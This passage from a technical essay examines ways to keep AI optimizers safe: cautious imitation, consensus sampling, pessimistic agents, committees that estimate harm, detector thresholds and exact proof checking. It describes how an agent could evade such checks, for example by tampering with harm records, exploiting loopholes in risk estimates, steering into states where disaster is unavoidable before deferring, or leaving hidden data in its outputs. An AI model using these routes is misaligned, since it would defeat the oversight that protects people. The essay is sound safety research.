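Every policy within a given divergence limit from the imitator is therefore also within that limit from the demonstrator. In the travel example, always giving the recommendation whose true probability is 0.22 would diverge from the agent by 1.5 nats and from the imitator by 2.2 nats. Taking an action that the agent never takes would make the divergence from both infinite.

This removes the error that comes from learning the base policy, but a KL budget can still let an optimizer make a rare disaster likely. A cap on the probability ratio would work better. If a system makes each option at most k times as likely as ν does, it also makes that option at most k times as likely as μ does, so Taylor's bound for quantilizers would apply to the real demonstrator and not just to a model of one.

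Sometimes no policy will fit the budget. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action has zero probability under ν and would require an infinite budget. The optimizer must then be free to do nothing and ask for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are encouraged by the limit on requests for help, but that limit applies to the imitator acting alone. An optimizer has reasons to seek out unusual situations, where the models disagree more, so it may have to ask much more often.

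### What stands in the way

Nobody can run this imitator on a realistic set of models, because it must track a weight for each one. Restricting the models to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but there would still be far too many. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore couldn't test their proposal. They suggest an ensemble of networks as a possible first step, but are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities. As with ensembles used as typicality detectors, the members could all give the same wrong answer.

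The proofs also require the true model to be in the collection. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model rarely does, but haven't proved it. Designers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they can only estimate.

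The imitator's need for help may be the main practical obstacle. If disagreement between the models leaves a 1% chance of asking the demonstrator at each token, the imitator will finish only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens without asking. Asking about whole answers or plans would mean fewer questions, but each would take the demonstrator longer to answer.

Commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also disagreed about how well a person's normal behaviour can guide a system in new situations. One argued that if designers can extend a reward to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. Another replied that rewards often reach further. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if it took steps that they would never have thought of. (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that avoiding inhuman behaviour could limit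 superhuman performance.)

### Versions that can run

Some more recent methods also act only where several models agree, but need less computation. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest of these, consensus sampling, which is designed for a group of k models of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes that output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. When s is 1, the chance of returning an output is proportional to the lowest probability that any model assigns it, much as in the cautious imitator.

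For any set of bad outputs, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. If each of those models produces something dangerous once in a million tries and R is 4, the limit is 4 in a million. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and answered all of them when R was 4. They present this as a sanity check, and 30 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 12%.

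The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. This overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so the algorithm would nearly always give no answer for long texts. The method is better suited to short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. It also can't remove a fault that too many of the models share. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because some of them work on many models.

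*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that moves to a new environment, such as a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city. The imitator has demonstrations from the old environment, but from the new one it has only recordings of the situations the expert went through, without the expert's actions. It keeps every policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly, follows one of these policies and uses a small group of the others as validators. As soon as any validator would act differently, the imitator stops or hands control to the expert.

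A small group is enough, by a symmetry argument. If someone draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution, the challenger has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the first to disagree. The full algorithm chooses its validators so that a similar limit applies to any policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. The number of validators it needs doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies.

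Goel and colleagues also extend the guarantee to experts who don't match any policy in the collection, though it weakens gradually as the mismatch grows. This addresses one of the main problems with the cautious imitator. For policies that don't involve chance, they show how to run the method efficiently by building on a standard learning procedure. They know of no comparable method for policies that involve chance, which include most language models. The guarantee covers an imitator that follows its chosen policy, but an optimizer could enter situations that appear in none of the expert's recordings, where nobody has checked that the validators would disagree in time.

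*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that doesn't need a collection of models. It asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is too different from those it already knows. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The agent needs a measure of distance between situations, and what it has learned in one must carry over to others nearby. If a situation has n dimensions, the proven upper bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With 10 dimensions, cutting that bound to a tenth takes 10^22 times as many steps.

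## Plan for the worst plausible model of the world

The restrictions described so far rule out some of an optimizer's options or penalize them. A pessimistic agent may choose any plan, but it judges each one by a low estimate of its reward. This makes unfamiliar plans unattractive, because at least one plausible model of the world usually predicts that they will go badly.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Running it would take far more computing power than anyone has, but they could prove theorems about it.

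### How the agent chooses

The agent has a large collection of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given everything that has happened so far and the next action. The agent gives each model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as the Bayesian imitator did with its models of the demonstrator. At every step, it does the following:

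1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their weights add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
2. For each plan, it works out the expected future reward under every model it kept. The lowest of these is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of a trusted mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action instead.

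Suppose three world-models disagree about a new burrito recipe.

| World-model | Weight | Reward from the new recipe | Reward from the usual recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 7% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averages over the models expects 0.83 from the new recipe and 0.59 from the usual one, so it tries the new one. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps models A and B. The new recipe's worst case across those models is 0.3 and the usual recipe's is 0.5, so the agent stays with the usual one.

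### Why it avoids unprecedented events

Let E be any event that the agent could recognize from its record of actions, observations and rewards. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem, called Probably Respecting Precedent, says that the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its starting weight. The constant c_E gets smaller as E gets harder to describe. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, or that it would be bad.

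The proof goes as follows.

1. Build a variant of the true model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its starting weight is c_E times w(μ).
2. Until E happens, no observation can favour one of these models over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E.
3. The true model's weight rarely falls far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/n of its starting value is at most 1/n.
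4. While μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, all the other models together weigh less than β, so the agent has to keep μ_E.
5. According to μ_E, any action that causes E is worth nothing. The agent therefore picks an action with a positive pessimistic value or, if there is none, lets the mentor choose.

Untestable variants also appeared in the theorem about imitation, where they helped an optimizer misbehave because the imitator averaged them in. Here they restrain the agent because it plans for the worst model it has kept.

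To see how strict β must be, let c_E be 2^−20, or about one in a million, and let w(μ) be 0.5. To keep the risk at 1%, the designers need

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.5 × 2^−20 ≈ 5 × 10^−9

With β at 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, c_E is 2^−100 and 1 − β must be about 4 × 10^−33. Letting the mentor act alone at first can bring w(μ) close to 1, as Cohen and Hutter point out, but in this example that only halves the risk. Letting the mentor act alone can't change c_E, because the two models make the same predictions about everything the mentor does before E happens.

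### Performance and the level of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They gave no convergence rate for either result.

Plaut and colleagues object that results of this kind don't count the agent's earlier mistakes against it. The proof compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that had blundered into a state where every action earns the same low reward would count as doing as well as possible. The safety theorem fills this gap only for unprecedented events that are simple enough for the chosen β.

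Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would outperform people. They suspect that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and an agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit these. The safety example, however, needs a β of 0.999999995, which is less demanding than it looks for patterns the agent can test. If a rival model starts with the same weight as the truth and gives each observation half the probability that the truth does, 28 observations push its weight below 5 × 10^−9. The strict setting still restricts the agent on plans that nobody has tried, and many of the possible gains over a person would come from such plans.

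In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could trust. Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in a comment, criticized both it and penalties on an AI's impact on the grounds that, without knowing what people value, it is hard to rule out every catastrophe and still have a useful system.

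### When the mentor takes the last step

In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1, and tails earns 0.5. They had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approached 1, but they proved that it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, their proof implies that the agent chooses heads at least 51% of the time in the long run.

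Let E be the event that an outside observer, who started with even odds between a fair coin and a slightly biased one, becomes 99% sure of the bias. E would have at most about a 1% chance of ever happening if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually with the agent in charge.

But E is a simple event without a precedent, so the safety theorem implies that, with β close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly won't take the action that first causes it. Both results hold, so the mentor must almost always take that action. The agent's choices bring the record to a point where E could happen next, and eventually the mentor takes over and the coin comes up heads.

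This is harmless in a coin game. With a real disaster, though, a mentor who would hardly ever cause it alone could cause it from a situation the agent created. The mentor must therefore be safe both in ordinary situations and in those the agent hands over, including some that no person would have got into.

### What else the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the agent's collection of world-models includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter suggest including all computable models, which would make the assumption harmless but the agent impossible to run. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that no practical collection can include the true model, because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

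If the agent's models don't include the true one, even a strict β may not help. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin and an agent whose only plausible models are two coins biased equally in opposite directions. Suppose one model gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%. After 10,000 flips, a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails favours one model by about 4 × 10^17 to 1. An agent with 1 − β at 5 × 10^−9 would then keep only that model, although both are wrong. If the flips continued forever, it would switch between the two infinitely often.

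Aryal and colleagues built a small agent for this situation. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions. It assigns no probabilities within a set and plans for the worst member. In a test where part of the environment was uncertain in this way, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. So far it handles only simple decisions with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers models that predict only the beginning of a history and leave some probability unassigned. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance.

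The event also has to be computable from the agent's record within the limits that define the collection. If a disaster leaves no trace in the record, the agent can at best judge that it is likely. Some events can't be computed at all. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes a proof that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. An algorithm can still block all the dangerous programs if it also blocks some harmless ones. An event with a time limit, such as a program causing damage within a million steps, can also be computable.

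The theorem covers only the action that immediately causes E. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 for ten steps and then makes E unavoidable, while a safe route earns 0.5 forever. With the same 10% discount, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, the first route is worth 0.65 even under μ_E, and the second is worth 0.5. The agent may take the first route and then, when every action leads to E, hand control to a mentor who can't prevent it. As michaelcohen points out, the theorem can also apply to the event of taking an action that will probably lead to E later, but that event may be much harder to compute than E.

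Finally, an unprecedented event may be harmless. In the numerical example, the agent protects every precedent whose c_E is at least 2^−20, and the other models' combined weight allows about a million of them. The 1% risk covers all these events together, because the guarantee fails for any of them only if the true model loses too much weight. But most of them may be as harmless as the first burrito with goat's cheese, and the agent still needs the mentor to cause each one first.

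Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studied an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. He proved that the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would help if every situation is far from anything it has experienced.

### Cautious estimates of harm

A separate check on another agent's actions can also be pessimistic. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. If one member is right, even if we don't know which, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The average estimate may be lower than the true probability. For example, if a theory with 2% of the weight predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the average is 2% and the highest estimate is 100%.

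The method selects plausible theories with the same α rule as the cautious imitator and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low in any situation. With a starting weight of 0.5 and a δ of 1%, α has to be below 0.005.

That seems far easier to achieve than a 1 − β of 5 × 10^−9, but here the true theory must include the correct account of harm. If that account takes 20 bits to specify, the theory's starting weight falls to 0.5 × 2^−20, and α must again be below about 5 × 10^−9. Designers can avoid this requirement only if they can tell the system what harm is or give it data about harm.

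As long as the records of harm are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the system probably keeps both theories until the first error in the records. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the check can then block the first attempt to tamper. After an error, the evidence favours the theory that predicts recorded harm.

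Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a threshold blew up the machine and ended the game. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a check that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a check that used the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10% risk at each step, since that compounds to a 93% risk over 25 steps.

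They list as an open problem how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Familiar events on a larger scale

Capping the proxy worked in the 100-feature example, but the designers had to know what to cap. A pessimistic agent in effect caps every quantity that is simple enough to describe. If the first feature is never above 4 in any ordinary outcome on record, exceeding 4 is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent stops at 4.

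The agent also does better in the two-feature case, where a cap on the proxy still let the optimizer choose an outcome worth −4.9 by making the second feature very large. If the agent also treats a second feature above 4 as unprecedented, any outcome it can use to reach the capped score of 4 is worth at least 1.66.

This partly answers the worry that the agent will do harm by repeating familiar actions in larger amounts, because an amount larger than any before is itself unprecedented. If a mentor has never used more than 300 litres of water in a day, using 301 or 1,001 is a new event.

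However, some of these events are simpler than others. The more bits a threshold takes to describe, the smaller its c_E, and round numbers take fewer bits than most others. If β is strict enough to protect the 1,000-litre threshold but none between 300 and 1,000, the theorem does not rule out the agent using more than three times the record. Nor does it rule out the agent using 300 litres every day, even if the mentor did so only once. If this would run the well dry, the theorem can cover that event, but perhaps only when the agent is about to draw the last bucket.

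More complicated combinations get less protection. Suppose harm occurs when the 100 features line up with a particular pattern of pluses and minuses that takes 100 bits to describe. An outcome that matches the pattern, with every feature about 1.17 above or below zero, is 11.7 standard deviations out in the pattern's direction. Each feature is ordinary and the sum of squares is within the 99% limit, so the simple precedents don't rule out this outcome. Protecting against this harm would require the 1 − β of 4 × 10^−33 from earlier.

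Pessimism therefore moves the edge to harms that are hard to describe and to amounts just below the next protected threshold. This is a real improvement when the proxy itself pushes toward the harm, because an unusually high reward is easy to describe in any model that already predicts rewards. The remaining danger comes mainly from side effects that build up while the reward stays within its usual range.

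Harm estimates have a similar weakness. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. They use the average estimate across theories instead of the highest, and their guarantee is relative to what the evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. They also warn that a long series of acceptable answers that each seem plausible could add up to a large effect, such as concentrating money or computing power in one actor's hands.

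If each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million harm then has a probability of about 2%. One suggested solution is to divide a fixed risk budget among all the answers. With a total budget of 0.1, each of the 1,000 answers could raise the log-odds by only 0.0001, and the probability of the harm would stay close to one in a million.

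## Set the threshold and count the value it gives up

Designers might respond to the relocation argument by shrinking the permitted region until the exploitable margin is too small to matter. This works well for some detectors and hardly at all for others. A strict threshold also rejects good options.

### Shrinking the ball

In the 100-feature example, the proxy rewards one feature and is accurate only up to a value of 4 for that feature. The table shows what the optimizer can do as the designers lower the share of ordinary outcomes they accept from the original 99%.

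| Ordinary outcomes accepted | Highest permitted score | True value of the chosen outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 11.65 | −3.65 |
| 50% | 9.97 | −1.97 |
| 10% | 9.08 | −1.08 |
| 1% | 8.37 | −0.37 |
| One in a million | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 2 in 10^23 | 4 | 4 |

Rejecting half of all ordinary outcomes lowers the highest score by only about 1.7. The optimizer's choice becomes as good as a random draw only when the designers accept as few as 1 in 500. Reaching 4 by adjusting the radius alone requires rejecting almost all ordinary outcomes, while capping the rewarded feature requires rejecting only 0.003% of them.

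The threshold has so little effect because ordinary outcomes all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. That distance averages about 10, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 however many features there are. With 1,000 features, cutting acceptance from 99% to 1% lowers the highest score only from 33.3 to 30.0.

A strict threshold can also leave a system with no ordinary way to do a job. Suppose the system has 20 ordinary options, and each one passes or fails the detector independently. If the detector accepts half of ordinary outcomes, the chance that it rejects all 20 is about one in a million. If it accepts 1%, that chance is 82%.

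### Where a stricter threshold works

Tightening works much better with few features. With 10 features instead of 100, accepting 90% of ordinary outcomes gives a radius of 4.00, which is where the proxy stops being accurate. Tightening beyond that gives up value. The chosen outcome is worth 3.06 at 50% acceptance and only 1.60 at 1%. Designers who don't know where the proxy fails can't tell whether tightening further will remove a danger or just lose value.

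Separate limits on each of the 100 features show both errors. If the proxy rewards a single feature, limits that accept 99% of ordinary outcomes already keep that feature's value to at most 3.89, and tightening them to accept only 1% lowers the value to 2.00 for no benefit. If the proxy is the sum of the features divided by 10, the same tightening lowers the highest score from 38.9 to 20.0, which is still far above 4.

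Even the strictest version of the typical-set test accepts an outcome with 10 in the rewarded feature and 0 everywhere else, so tightening the test cannot rule that outcome out.

A learned detector can get worse as its threshold rises. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the density model nearly always ranked house numbers as more typical than familiar photographs. A threshold strict enough to reject half of the familiar photographs would still accept about 95% of the house numbers. A stricter threshold removes false accepts only if the detector gives them low scores, and nothing steers an optimizer toward low-scoring ones.

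Tightening a limit on probability has a more predictable effect. Cutting a quantilizer's multiplier from 1,000 to 100 cuts its harm bound to a tenth. Halving a KL budget from 10 nats to 5 has a weaker effect, lowering the highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event only from 76% to 41%.

So the reply is right when the designers can limit probabilities directly, or when the detector measures a few variables that include the ones the proxy rewards. It is weakest when the detector computes a single typicality score from many variables, as most learned detectors do.

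### Rare outcomes need a large factor

A limit on probability gives up value in a different way. Suppose ordinary behaviour produces an excellent outcome with probability p, and the restriction lets the system make any outcome at most k times as likely. The system then produces the excellent outcome with probability at most kp. To make that outcome nearly certain, the designers have to set k to about 1/p, which also lets the system make any rare harm up to about 1/p times as likely.

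Google reported in 2016 that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which gives an estimate of p for that move. A quantilizer with a q of 0.001 would therefore play it at most one time in ten. To be able to play it every time, the quantilizer would have to multiply probabilities by up to 10,000, which would also let a one-in-a-million disaster happen as often as once in a hundred tries. This is harmless in Go, where the worst a move can do is lose the game, but the same factor would be hard to accept for a system that runs a chemical plant.

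The professional player Fan Hui says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the estimate came from AlphaGo's calculations and that no experienced human would ever have played the move. If he is right about the move, the true p is lower than the model's, and a restriction measured against real players would have needed an even larger factor. But the best human play also includes moves that humans hardly ever make. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated odds, and it won him that game.

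A rare move isn't necessarily a good one, either. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the company that built AlphaGo, points out in the same account that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a creative move must also be effective. A restriction loose enough to allow move 37 also allows bad moves that are just as rare, so separating them requires another criterion.

A strong player's overall play can be atypical even when no single move is. Suppose an ordinary player finds the best move half the time and a stronger player finds it three quarters of the time. Over 100 moves, the stronger player's KL divergence from the ordinary one is about 13 nats. Playing move 37 with certainty gives a divergence of 9.2 nats.

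Taylor makes the same point in remarking that every new way of making burritos produces burritos that were previously improbable. A reply in the comments on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggests measuring novelty by the length of the modification needed instead. The designers would describe ordinary burrito-making as a program that makes random choices, and permit any short modification of that program. A new recipe might then count as a small change even though its burritos were improbable before. But the theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that switching to pursuing the proxy can also be a fairly short change. The designers would have to set the limit below the length of the shortest dangerous modification, and nobody knows that length.

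Cohen and colleagues write that their approach offers a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". They accept losing the very best performance and have no plan for reaching it. That seems to be what a tight limit on probability allows, since an optimizer under such a limit can make good behaviour that is already common nearly certain, but can't produce behaviour far better than that.

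### Better results without stranger ones

It doesn't follow that every superhuman outcome must be atypical. Suppose 100 cooks each estimate how long to heat a filling, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The average of their estimates has an error of about 1 second. Over many burritos, a system that uses the average will beat every one of the cooks, while its heating times stay in the middle of ordinary practice. (Averaging keeps any error that all the cooks share.)

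Whether such a result counts as typical depends on the measure. When the ideal is the ordinary average, an ordinary outcome comes within 0.1 of it on any one feature about 8% of the time, but on all 100 features together only about once in 10^110 tries. An outcome that close on all 100 falls inside the ball, because it is near the centre, but fails the typical-set test. A cap on how much more likely the system may make whole outcomes would also practically rule it out, even though none of its features is extreme.

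A detector that measures how far each variable is from its usual range therefore leaves much more room to improve results by reducing errors than a limit on the probability of complete outcomes does.

### New results from familiar steps

A system might also reach new results by combining ordinary steps. Language models provide some evidence about how often this happens. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to do anything that the base model (the version before this training) couldn't.

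Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a mathematics contest, a base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

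Guessing could explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model solved 25 problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain of reasoning. They also added a small KL penalty. It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so this penalty did not preserve the base model's range.

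If they are right, much of the gain from this training requires only a modest increase in the probability of good outputs. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts. Raising its success rate to one half multiplies that probability by 128, and the same factor would raise a one-in-a-billion chance of harm to at most about one in 8 million. Designers could get that improvement from a quantilizer or from best-of-N.

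Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Outcome RL Buys* from 20 released models and their bases. Most of the improvement came from models finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more reliably. Newly solved problems, which the base model got wrong in all eight tries, added at most 2.1 percentage points after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

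Other experiments did find new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes small models trained from scratch on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems it also improved pass@128, if the training problems were just beyond what the model could already solve. The researchers think this reconciles the two sides, since standard mathematics and coding tests cover material that base models already know well.

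In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small model learned to use an arithmetic pattern that the researchers had removed from its training puzzles. The base model could write the pattern but very rarely did on the puzzles that required it, even with 512 times the training budget.

The training needs some successes to start from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that common methods compare each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In each of three rounds, they had a teacher supply worked solutions to about 20 problems near the point where every attempt fails. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Part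 of the novelty therefore came from outside the base model, through the teacher's solutions.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between a base model having the individual skills a solution requires and having some chance of producing the complete solution. In tests on three small models, having all the skills was not enough. Training failed when the model never sampled a complete solution, but worked well after the model had a little practice at combining the skills.

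Qu's distinction matters for anyone setting a limit. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it produces a complete solution about once in a million tries. A limit that lets each step become twice as likely is enough to make the solution certain, while a limit on the whole solution would have to allow a factor of a million. New results can therefore come from familiar steps, but the same compounding lets a step-by-step limit permit a coordinated disaster. Designers who loosen the limit on whole plans to allow new results also allow such disasters.

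These studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the systems that solved major open problems in 2026, so they are better evidence about how reinforcement learning works than about how much it can achieve.

### A proof that no person would have written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had passed 250,000 pages, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

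This text is extremely atypical by any measure of resemblance to past mathematics, so a detector trained on human proofs would probably reject it. Yet some of its ingredients are familiar. In a four-page note, Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which had already been used to settle a related problem about curves over finite fields, and credits Claude with the decisive idea of how to imitate that method for the whole numbers.

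Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It accepts any valid proof, however strange, so nobody had to judge whether this one looked normal. If people want only that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, and the kernel works correctly, the proxy and true value agree on everything it accepts. The exploitable margin is then zero, so there is no need to limit how hard the optimizer searches.

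The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four checks to make before believing an AI-written Lean proof. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how this proof passed them.

- The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the definition that already existed in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had checked it long before.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and their exported proofs were identical.
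- Nobody may have slipped in an extra axiom or altered a definition. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib.
- Lean itself must not have let an error through. Several independently written kernels accepted the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof the next day. It was the second such case within three months. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about equations for fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean.

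All four checks concern ways a checker could wrongly accept a proof, a risk real enough that people bet on it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated proof that passes the standard comparison tool but is flawed, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to notice. On the community's forum, Lean Zulip (2025), one user recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately came up with many ways to cheat it. Using several independent kernels helps because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them.

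Lean is a programming language, so a proof file could also delete everything on the reader's hard drive. In an account quoted on skybrian-links, Buzzard describes receiving a 1,076-line file in which an AI had formalized a counterexample. He scanned it for destructive code and then compiled it, all in less than five minutes. For the Riemann hypothesis, Maier reports that volunteers repeated the build on an isolated system with no network access.

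This is the best example of an outcome that is new in value but ordinary in every way that affects safety. The designers of the check limited how the file could affect computers and the library's definitions, so they did not need to limit how strange the mathematics in the proof could be.

### How far exact checking reaches

A few other fields have similarly good checks. Anyone can verify a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, and a program can check whether a circuit meets a formal specification. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That is plausible for capability, because a reliable test provides a training reward and a way to discard failures.

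It says less about safety. A test can be exact about one property and leave out others that people care about, even in mathematics. Mathematicians want explanations as well as true theorems, and Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Lean doesn't check for clarity, and the archive contains none. The harm is slight in mathematics because people can look for a simpler proof later.

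The omission is more serious where the tested property gives somebody power. A correct factorization can break the encryption that protects a bank. Yudkowsky's example is making AI better at making AI. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error on a fixed test, so an optimizer can search for such methods far beyond anything people have tried. The test doesn't measure what the resulting model will do with its new abilities.

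Most of what people want from a powerful system has no exact test. A hospital that changes how it treats patients has to wait years for some of the results, and the people affected may disagree about which results count. For such tasks, designers still need to restrict how unusual the system's actions may be. They can make the restriction looser for variables they have good reason to think harmless, such as the wording of a proof, and stricter for others, such as money spent or access to other computers. This recovers some of the value lost under a single strict threshold, but only to the extent that the designers know which variables matter for safety.

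## Combine several checks and refer doubtful cases to people

Designers who don't know which variables matter for safety can use several detectors that are sensitive to different variables, and permit only the options that all of them accept. The optimizer then picks the best-scoring permitted option.

In the 100-feature example, the ball limited the distance from the centre to 11.65, and the separate checks limited each feature to 3.89. Applying both limits still accepts at least 98% of ordinary outcomes. Suppose the proxy rewards some of the features equally, on the same scale as before, and is accurate only up to a score of 4.

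| Features the proxy rewards | Highest score, ball only | Highest score, separate limits only | Highest score, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.65 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 11.65 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| 9 | 11.65 | 11.67 | 11.65 |
| 100 | 11.65 | 38.9 | 11.65 |

For each of these proxies, combining the two checks works exactly as well as using the better one alone. This helps designers who can't tell which check suits their proxy, but it doesn't help when both are too loose.

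### Independent and shared errors

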